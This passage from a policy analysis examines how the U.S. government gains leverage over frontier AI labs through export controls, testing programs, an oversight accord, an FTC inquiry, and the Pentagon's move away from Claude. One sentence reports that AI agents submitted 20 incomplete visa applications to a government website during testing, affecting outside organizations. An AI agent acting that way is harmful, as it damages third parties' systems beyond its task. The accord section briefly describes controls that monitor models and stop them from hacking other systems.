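Overseas data centers create a different risk because their chips may need an export license. Suppose the lab plans a data center in Malaysia that would support $3 billion in yearly sales. It may qualify for the exemption for American companies if it owns the building, but if it rents from a Malaysian operator, the chips may need a license, and a six-month delay would postpone up to $1.5 billion in sales. In the Emirates, even American owners need prior approval. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would join a one-gigawatt project there that the Emirati company G42 would build, so both companies depend on the U.S. government's permission for chips.

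The risk to staff is harder to estimate in dollars. Suppose the lab employs 2,000 researchers, of whom 1,100 are American citizens, 300 are permanent residents and 600 hold temporary visas. An order like the one in June would bar the 600 visa holders from using the lab's own model, including people who might be needed to fix whatever worried the government. A clearance requirement would exclude the permanent residents as well, 900 people in all, because neither group normally qualifies, and many of the citizens would have to wait months for an investigation. If jhallard is right that a lab's position depends on about 200 people, losing even 50 or 60 of them could do more lasting damage than losing 18 days of sales.

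### Cold War practice and the cost of heavy use

Clearances mattered far more to Cold War contractors than they do to the labs, because a company that made nearly all its sales to the military needed access to secrets for much of its work. This reinforced the control the government already had as the source of the company's income. Export licences matter more to the labs. Lockheed in 1962 sold mainly to its own government, so a ban on foreign sales would have hurt it much less than it would hurt a lab with customers all over the world.

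Cold War export controls also had a narrower target than the Fable 5 order, which applied to every foreign country and to foreigners living in the United States. The United States and its allies mainly restricted sales to the Soviet bloc, a small market for most American companies. Presidents sometimes used licenses to send a political message, as when Carter stopped the sale of a Sperry Univac computer to the Soviet news agency TASS in 1978 after trials of dissidents.

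Removing foreign experts carried risks then too. In 1950 the US government took away the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, because it suspected him of being a communist. It kept him in the country for five years and then let him leave for China, where he led the development of its missiles.

The main objection to heavy export controls is that customers will look for suppliers that Washington can't cut off. William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls reduce the income American companies need for their next products and encourage other countries to develop substitutes, as happened with satellites, powerful computers and encryption. But he thinks loose controls also fail, because some exports will reach China and Russia whatever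 precautions companies take.

Reactions to the June order followed his prediction. Kohli (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, used the order to argue that India needs its own AI. CEPA, a think tank that studies Europe, reported anger among Europeans and gains for Chinese competitors. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, argued that Washington was not aiming a kill switch at Europe or any other ally. He may be right about the motive, but a hospital in Lyon would still lose the model, and its managers would have the same reason to arrange a backup.

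These are opinions from the first weeks, and Anthropic has grown rapidly, with no mass departure of customers. Earlier cases suggest that substitutes can take a long time to develop and still disappoint. In the 1960s the United States held up the sale of a powerful computer that France wanted for nuclear weapons research. The French government responded in part by creating a national computer company, which never caught up with IBM and merged with a partly American-owned firm about ten years later.

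Unlike France, a country that now wants an alternative to American AI doesn't have to start from nothing. Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the models that could reproduce Fable 5's exploit in Anthropic's tests, and Moonshot has published the weights of earlier Kimi models for anyone to download. A foreign customer that runs such a model on its own computers gives up some quality, but the Commerce Department can't cut off its access with a letter. Each customer that makes this choice also reduces the foreign revenue that officials could threaten the next time they want something from an American lab.

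## Regulation and pre-release testing

Federal contracts bring Anthropic less than 1% of its revenue, but government authority over whether a lab may sell its models would affect all of it. Such authority could make a lab dependent on the government even if no agency bought anything from it. As of early December 2026, no federal law required a lab to get permission before releasing a model in the United States. Officials relied instead on voluntary arrangements, which the major labs had joined.

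### Rules and approvals

A general rule applies the same conditions, published in advance, to every company it covers. For example, a law might require anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents. Complying could be expensive, but a lab that complied could sell its model regardless of what officials thought of its managers.

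Under discretionary approval, a company can't sell a product until an official agrees, and the official is free to refuse. An official who had to approve anything that passed a published test, as the agency that certifies aircraft instruments does, would have little to bargain with.

Suppose two rival labs each have a new model that would add $4 billion a year in sales. A rule that makes both wait 30 days costs each about $330 million in sales without giving either an advantage. If an official can instead approve one model in 30 days and the other in 120, the second lab loses almost $1 billion more, and some of its customers may switch to its rival. The second lab would therefore have good reason to try to please the official.

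A lab that needed approval for every major model would be in a similar position to a company with one dominant customer. It would return to its regulator at least as often as Lockheed had to go back to the Pentagon for new orders.

Officials can also use an approval to get concessions they could not easily require by rule. In July 2025 the Federal Communications Commission approved Skydance's purchase of Paramount, which owns the television network CBS. Skydance had promised to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias in CBS News and to have no diversity programs. By law, the commission had to decide whether the deal served the public interest, which left it plenty of room to negotiate.

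Rules and approvals both give officials discretion, but to different degrees. The Food and Drug Administration uses judgment when it decides whether to approve a drug, but a statute lists the grounds for refusal, and the company can challenge a refusal in court. Officials who enforce a general rule still choose whom to investigate and what settlement to accept.

### Testing before release

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agreements let government evaluators examine models before and after release, including on classified systems.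 Developers often give evaluators versions with weaker safeguards or none. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations.

The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI lacks permanent legal standing, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* in Tom's Hardware. The administration can easily change who runs CAISI. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the director's job after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic.

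Pre-release test results do not legally determine whether a lab can release a model or keep it on sale. Anthropic worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, but officials used export controls against the model three days after it went on sale. A company with a formal licence could at least have demanded the legal grounds for revoking it.

On June 2, President Trump created a second voluntary system by executive order. A developer can give the government up to 30 days with a new model before sharing it with "trusted partners," the first outside organizations to use it. The National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are powerful enough to qualify. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the order states that it does not authorize mandatory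 licensing or clearance. The public may wait longer than 30 days because a general release usually follows partner access, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026) points out.

Once a developer joins, officials have a lot of discretion. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) notes that the order defines no standard for designating a model and sets no deadlines for officials to respond. Developers receive their results only "as appropriate" and have little means of challenging a designation. Agencies also help choose the trusted partners. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, warned that this could allow "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

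According to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), the White House finished the detailed framework by its August 1 deadline but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without the text, outsiders can't check whether officials treat rival labs alike.

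The Cairo Review describes the arrangement as "state access without formal state control." It adds that several AI executives reportedly believe the government now expects early access to advanced models and regular consultation before major launches. If they are right, a lab may not feel free to decline, even though the order imposes no penalty for declining.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. As Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains, the companies agreed on a single page to four layers of oversight:

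- internal controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that receives reports from the other two groups

Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it is not a law, and a company that breaks it faces no penalty under its terms. The accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

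At a later meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. They also said they aim to have their board committees meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

These promises might gain some legal force indirectly, because a company that tells customers or investors it has controls it lacks could face a claim for deception. The promises apply to all six companies, so they give officials little power to favor one over another.

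### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new interagency group called the Super Intelligence Force. Its report to the president is due within 120 days, around February 2027. The group is officially meant to coordinate and recommend, but its members have considerable powers of their own. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the vice chairs as Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is also a member.

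The force now brings together officials who buy AI, investigate its makers and advise the president on new rules, which could make it easier for them to combine their leverage. In 1949, by contrast, the Atomic Energy Commission wanted AT&T's help but did not control the antitrust suit against it. The officials may not trade favors, and the FTC still needs evidence and legal grounds to act against a lab.

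The force first demanded that labs report safety incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Accounts conflict on whether reporting is legally required. *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), a summary by the news aggregator AiSeek, described it as mandatory from October 9, with unspecified penalties. Later accounts that it is not yet required are more convincing. The force's charter reportedly proposes studying whether to make reporting a legal duty, and on October 17 Clayton still described this as under consideration.

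Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports Clayton's statement that officials "immediately told" the company to help the affected organizations repair their systems and prevent a repeat. Anthropic would have had good reasons to do this without being told.

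Clayton has cited the way the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Reserve manage risk as a model for AI oversight. The Federal Reserve supervises large banks through continuous, mostly confidential examinations, and banks often change their practices when an examiner objects, without waiting for a formal order. A similar system for AI would give officials more bargaining power than a published list of duties would.

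### The Federal Trade Commission inquiry

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on September 30, 2026, that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It can demand documents and testimony and ask a court to enforce those demands. An open investigation does not mean any lab has broken the law.

The Federal Trade Commission usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Instead, it often negotiates a settlement, and the resulting order can last 20 years. If the company violates the order, it can face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The order can also restrict how a company uses its technology. In 2023, for instance, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to stop using facial recognition for security for five years.

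The FTC therefore enforces a general rule but negotiates the consequences with each company separately. A lab under investigation might want to please the administration, as AT&T perhaps did during its antitrust case. It could also refuse to settle, and the FTC would then have to prove its claims.

### Bills in Congress

As of December 2, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July. It would set rules on risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports for developers that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

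The sponsors' original bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in those areas. In November, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte has not agreed to her changes. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Trump can veto their bills. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), rules on frontier models have support in both parties, but divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

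### Powers outside Washington

California and the European Union already have binding rules for frontier developers. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. A similar New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Since August 2025, Illinois has barred companies from offering therapy conducted by AI in place of a licensed professional.

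The state fines are small for a frontier lab. California's maximum fine is $1 million, which a lab with $40 billion in yearly sales takes in about every 13 minutes. The European Union can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $1.2 billion for the same lab. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, gained the power to enforce the rules for these models in August 2026. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, so it has more explicit authority over model sales than any American agency. Companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts.

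| Measure | Legal force | Penalty | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | Voluntary | No fine for declining | CAISI and each lab |
| June order's 30-day review | Voluntary | None in the order | The National Security Agency designates models; labs choose whether to join |
| White House accord | Voluntary | None | Each company, with its auditor and board |
| Super Intelligence Force's reporting demand | Disputed | Unspecified | Clayton's group |
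| FTC inquiry | Binding law, but no finding so far | Court orders or a settlement, with fines for later violations | FTC commissioners and courts |
| California law | Binding | Up to $1 million per violation | State attorney general and courts |
| New York law | Binding from January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | State attorney general and courts |
| Illinois therapy law | Binding | Up to $10,000 per violation | State licensing department |
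| EU rules for general-purpose models | Binding | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible withdrawal | European Commission, with review by EU courts |

The federal government has tried to limit states' power to regulate AI. In December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. The FTC later proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override some state rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) emphasizes that none of these measures is a statute. But pressure may change state laws even without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original.

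### Does regulation bind more tightly than contracts?

Regulation arguably gives the government more leverage over a lab than federal contracts do, because it can affect more of the lab's revenue. If a lab with $40 billion in annual sales earned 1% of that from the government, losing every federal contract would cost it $400 million a year. A ban on all its sales would cost that much in less than four days. The lab could also replace an agency with other customers, but only the US government could let it sell in the United States again.

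Today's voluntary programs could develop into such a power. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the June framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Officials would already have a benchmark, trained evaluators and an established practice of seeing models early. Congress would only need to make participation compulsory and let an agency block a release.

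The opposing view is that courts, Congress and lobbying make regulation hard to use this way. Trump says the SEC will soon require companies to use the term "super intelligence." A binding requirement would probably need a formal rulemaking process with a cost-benefit study, and it could face a First Amendment challenge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). SEC staff could still question companies' filings without a new rule. That would matter more to OpenAI, which needs SEC clearance for its planned stock market listing, than to a company that has already sold its shares.

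Lobbying may have weakened the June order before Trump signed it. He postponed a broader version on May 21, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The earlier draft had a 90-day review instead of a 30-day one. But the industry does not always win. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and in 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law over a technology trade group's objections.

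Some companies have also asked for regulation, which makes it look less like a way to control them. But much of what the industry wants is a general rule. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues for one national standard instead of different state requirements. Such a standard would cost companies something but make officials' decisions easier to predict. Amodei's proposal to let the government block dangerous models went further.

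Both views are partly right because they concern different kinds of regulation. General rules can affect all of a lab's revenue without giving officials much control over what else it does. Discretionary approval could give them that control, but no American statute requires it for the domestic release of a model. Labs may join the voluntary programs partly because officials hold other powers over them, such as export controls and the supply-chain risk designation. How much those powers matter is unclear, because OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to government testing in 2024, before officials had used either one against a lab. Labs may also value the government's expertise and its help in finding dangerous flaws.

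The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the release of "catastrophically risky" models, according to Lau and colleagues. If the next Congress tied that authority to a published test, a deadline and a right of appeal, a lab that passed could sell its model even during a dispute with the Pentagon. If an official could instead decide which models were "catastrophically risky", a lab would need that official's goodwill each time it had a new model to sell.

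## How far the government depends on the labs

Government agencies need the labs' models, though sceptics and their critics mostly ask what the labs need from the government. An official who punishes a lab may deprive the government of something it can't easily get elsewhere. In 2026 the Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Claude, and other agencies sought Anthropic's newest models while the Pentagon was fighting the company in court. The Pentagon was eventually able to replace Claude because several other labs wanted the work.

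### Threats that hurt both sides

In Emerson's theory, one side's advantage is the difference between how much each depends on the other. Suppose officials threaten to suspend a lab's newest model for a month, which would cost the lab $300 million. Agencies use the same model to find flaws in their software. If a rival's model works as well and switching to it costs $20 million, carrying out the threat would cost the government much less than it would cost the lab. If no other model is good enough and a month without the lab's model would expose agencies to $300 million in damage from cyberattacks, the suspension would hurt both sides equally, and the lab would have good reason to doubt that officials would go through with it.

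This reasoning treats the government as a single decision maker, but the officials who make a threat may not be the ones it harms. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported one such case in June, while the Commerce Department's export order was in force. The NSA's staff had to work without the model, but the White House, which had imposed the limits, did not. Officials may therefore pressure the labs even when doing so harms the government as a whole more than it helps.

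### Who pays for research

Cold War contractors had bargaining power too, mainly because they knew more than anyone else about the weapons they built. But the government had usually paid for the research behind those weapons, and it paid for much of the country's other research.

War on the Rocks' *Who Pays for America's Research and Development?* (2026) compares federal research funding in 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, with funding in 2023. In 1957 the federal government funded nearly two-thirds of American research and development. About 85% of that money went to defense, so defense accounted for more than half of the national total. By 2023 the federal share had fallen below a fifth, and about 49% of it went to defense. AAU, an association of research universities, puts the 2023 shares at 18% for the federal government and 75% for business. Defense therefore accounted for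 about 9% of the national total that year.

The federal share of U.S. research and development funding peaked at about two-thirds in 1964, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Research and Development Funding* (2021). It then fell, partly because business spending grew quickly. But federally funded research has also declined relative to the economy since 1964, when it reached 1.86% of national output, according to NCSES, the federal agency for science statistics.

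These totals cover every field from farming to medicine, so they don't measure how much the Pentagon needs any one AI lab. The Defense Department still provides more money for engineering research than any other federal agency. Even at the height of federal funding, private money produced some important inventions, as it had with the transistor in 1947. But the figures help explain why the military has to buy frontier models from companies that developed them for other customers. The Pentagon could influence a bomber's design from the start when it paid for the work, whereas Anthropic had already trained Claude to refuse some requests before the Pentagon asked for changes.

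The government would also find it hard to outspend the labs. NCSES's *Trends in U.S. R&D Performance and Funding* puts total American research spending in 2023 at $939.6 billion and defense research at roughly $83 billion. OpenAI's operating costs in the third quarter of 2026 were $20.9 billion, an annual rate of about $84 billion. Much of that pays for serving customers rather than for research, but it is about as much as all defense research spending in 2023.

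### Replacing Claude

On February 27, when Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, Claude was the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to CBS News' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI technology*. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the U.S. military used Claude in its operations. Hegseth said Anthropic would keep supplying the department during the six-month phase-out, even though he called the company a security risk.

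Anthropic may never have a stronger bargaining position than it had that weekend, but it did not threaten to cut off the military. It could not access the copies of Claude already on the department's systems, so it could only have withheld technical help and later versions.

Contractors expected replacing Claude to be slow. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) quoted the chief executive of one contractor, RunSafe Security, who thought certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff were stalling because they expected the dispute to end. Others had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel.

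The Pentagon moved faster than that but still missed its deadline. Emil Michael told reporters on September 10 that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, and that work on Maven, the military's main intelligence platform, had moved "months ago," according to Vincent. On October 5 the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether. In the BBC's report, republished as MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, several people familiar with the matter contradicted Michael, saying that the military had still been using Claude a week earlier, including for operations against Iran, and that it was built into Maven. Michael had a reason to play down the difficulty of switching, which contractors who had built systems around Claude had a reason to exaggerate.

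Civilian agencies had simpler uses to replace. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* described several of them in the first days after the order.

| Agency | Use of Claude | How hard it was to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Coding by roughly 100 engineers | Easy, according to the department, which moved to OpenAI and Google tools and began testing Grok |
| State | A chatbot for thousands of staff | Probably easy, because the chatbot already used several models |
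| NASA | One pilot chatbot and one planned chatbot | Unclear whether NASA had another model ready |
| Defense | Intelligence analysis and military operations on classified networks | About seven months |

How hard Claude was to replace seems to have depended more on how an agency had used it than on how good it was. An engineer can quickly switch to another coding assistant. But in Maven, Palantir had built prompts and sequences of tasks with Anthropic's coding tool, and replacing Claude meant rebuilding and testing them.

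The Pentagon has tried to avoid relying on a single lab again. Michael said that doing so was a mistake even apart from the dispute, because the lab's model might have fallen behind its competitors. On May 1 the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The department said it wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock," in which a customer can't leave a supplier without great expense.

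Only three of the eight companies on the Pentagon's list, SpaceX, OpenAI and Google, train models that compete directly with Anthropic's best, so most of the eight could not replace Claude with a model of their own. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) points out that SpaceX is on the list as the owner of xAI. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly provide computing and host other companies' models. Some of the eight did not yet have formal contracts when the department made its announcement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, offered Google's Gemini before it added Grok and ChatGPT, which happened only on August 31.

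It is hard to tell how much quality the military lost. Michael said Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much as four hours on government systems. But that official blamed the government's platform, which didn't let staff build agents or connect a model to their email, and putting Claude on the same platform would not have removed those limits.

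### The demand for Mythos

Agencies were much less willing to do without Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model for finding security flaws. On April 14, less than three weeks after Judge Lin suspended Trump's order, the White House budget office emailed Cabinet departments that it was preparing safeguards so that they could use the model. The email did not promise access, according to NDTV Profit's *White House Works To Give US Agencies Access To Anthropic Mythos AI*, a Bloomberg report. The recipients included Defense Department officials, and the Treasury was already seeking access to Mythos to look for flaws in its own software.

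Three days later, senior White House officials met Amodei. Trump then said that a deal with Anthropic was "possible" and that its people could be "of great use," according to Noury (2026), *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*. Attack of the Fanboy's *The Pentagon called Anthropic a supply chain risk and banned it* reports that an unnamed official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use the company's products. That claim comes from one person, but later events suggest that demand was broad.

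In June, agencies were still asking for Mythos without clear instructions from the White House, according to *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, got full access to an early version that month, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

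Civilian agencies also went back to buying Anthropic's ordinary models. On October 27 the General Services Administration agreed to a 40% discount on Claude for federal, state, local and tribal governments. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) says that about 500 government organizations in the United States use Claude, and that use by federal civilian agencies grew about twentyfold in a year. In one of its examples, a federal security team used Mythos to find and fix a flaw that could have let an attacker take over a critical system. Human testers had missed the flaw a month earlier. These figures and examples are Anthropic's own, from an announcement meant to attract more customers.

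Anthropic also estimates that the discount will save governments $1 billion. If all of the saving comes from the 40% discount, governments would spend about $1.5 billion on Claude after the discount. The announcement doesn't give a period for the estimate. If it covers one year, that spending would equal about 2% of Anthropic's sales at the third-quarter rate, so government would still provide little of the company's income even as agencies came to rely on it more.

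The Department of Health and Human Services announced in October that it intended to buy Claude without competing bids, according to The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026). Agencies normally have to justify such a purchase, often by explaining why only one supplier can meet their needs. The department may need Claude because staff have already built tools around it rather than because it is better. Either reason would make it harder for the department to switch to a competitor.

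### Models the government could run itself

Officials could depend less on the labs by using open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. No company could withdraw such a model, and the military could retrain it to stop refusing tasks, which would settle the Pentagon's main complaint about Claude. Nvidia's agreement covers its Nemotron models, many of which are open-weight, rather than its chips.

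An open-weight model may be all an agency needs to translate or summarize documents, but it is a weaker substitute for Mythos. Although the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could reproduce Fable 5's exploit, writing an exploit for a known flaw is easier than finding an unknown one. A Chinese model would also be an awkward choice for a classified network. And an agency that relies on open-weight models still needs some company to keep paying for better ones and giving them away.

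Training a frontier model inside the government would take longer. The government owns few AI chips and would have to recruit researchers whom the labs pay far more than civil servants earn. If jhallard is right that there is no settled recipe for a frontier model, money and chips alone would not be enough. The government could more plausibly adapt models that others have trained, as it tests and configures commercial software for secret networks.

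### AI investment and the economy

The harshest measures against a lab could also damage the wider economy. Anthropic has committed to purchases and leases worth roughly 3% of annual US GDP, spread over many years. It is also a major customer of SpaceX, and Alphabet owns a large stake in Anthropic. If officials drove Anthropic into bankruptcy, they would hurt both companies, which supply AI to the Pentagon, along with many ordinary investors.

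This gives officials a reason to avoid destroying a large lab, but they could still impose smaller penalties, such as withholding a contract or delaying one model, without causing anyone to default. The damage from a bankruptcy might also be temporary if other labs took over the customers and data centers, as David Sacks argued when he ruled out a federal bailout. Despite the economic risk, Hegseth announced a boycott that threatened nearly half of Anthropic's sales. The company was much smaller then, so the same decision would be more dangerous now.

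### Could the labs act together?

The government depends on the labs as a group but can usually replace any one of them, which is the best argument against giving its dependence much weight. Suppose three labs have models good enough for a military task. If all three refuse, the Pentagon can't do the task as well, but if only one refuses, the Pentagon gives the work to the other two. The lab that refused then loses a customer without changing what the military does, which is roughly what happened to Anthropic.

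The labs also compete on price for civilian agencies' business. Anthropic's 40% discount followed OpenAI's offer of 50% off usage charges in a 27-month agreement, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026). Agencies don't have to buy a minimum amount from Anthropic (Wilkinson, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, 2026), so they can leave if a competitor offers something better.

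Competition protects the government less when one lab is clearly ahead. For a few months in the spring of 2026, agencies that wanted the best tool for finding software flaws had to deal with Anthropic. But such a lead may not last, and a lab that waits too long to use its advantage may lose it. Michael said that the leading company changes every month, and perhaps every week.

An open agreement among the labs to refuse the Pentagon seems unlikely. Competitors who jointly refuse to serve a customer risk breaking antitrust law, and the Federal Trade Commission is already investigating the labs. The labs also have different interests. SpaceX, with its large federal business, would risk much more than Anthropic did. Technology companies supported Anthropic's lawsuit, but its rivals still took the work.

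Employees have tried to coordinate, although their companies have not. In the week of the May agreements, hundreds of Google employees urged the company's chief executive to reject classified AI work, according to the Los Angeles Times. Google signed anyway. A letter does a company little harm, while losing its best researchers could set it back by months, but there was no sign of mass resignations over the agreements.

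The labs could have a similar effect without agreeing to anything if each separately trained its models to refuse the same tasks. The Pentagon would meet the same refusal whichever lab it chose. Michael says the companies currently disagree about restrictions and will negotiate them, and a single willing lab with a good enough model would let the military avoid the others' limits.

Companies can work together more easily against a proposed law, because antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby the government jointly. They would also have more reason to cooperate if Congress proposed requiring a licence for every frontier model, because no lab could gain by replacing a rival the way OpenAI did when the Pentagon dropped Anthropic.
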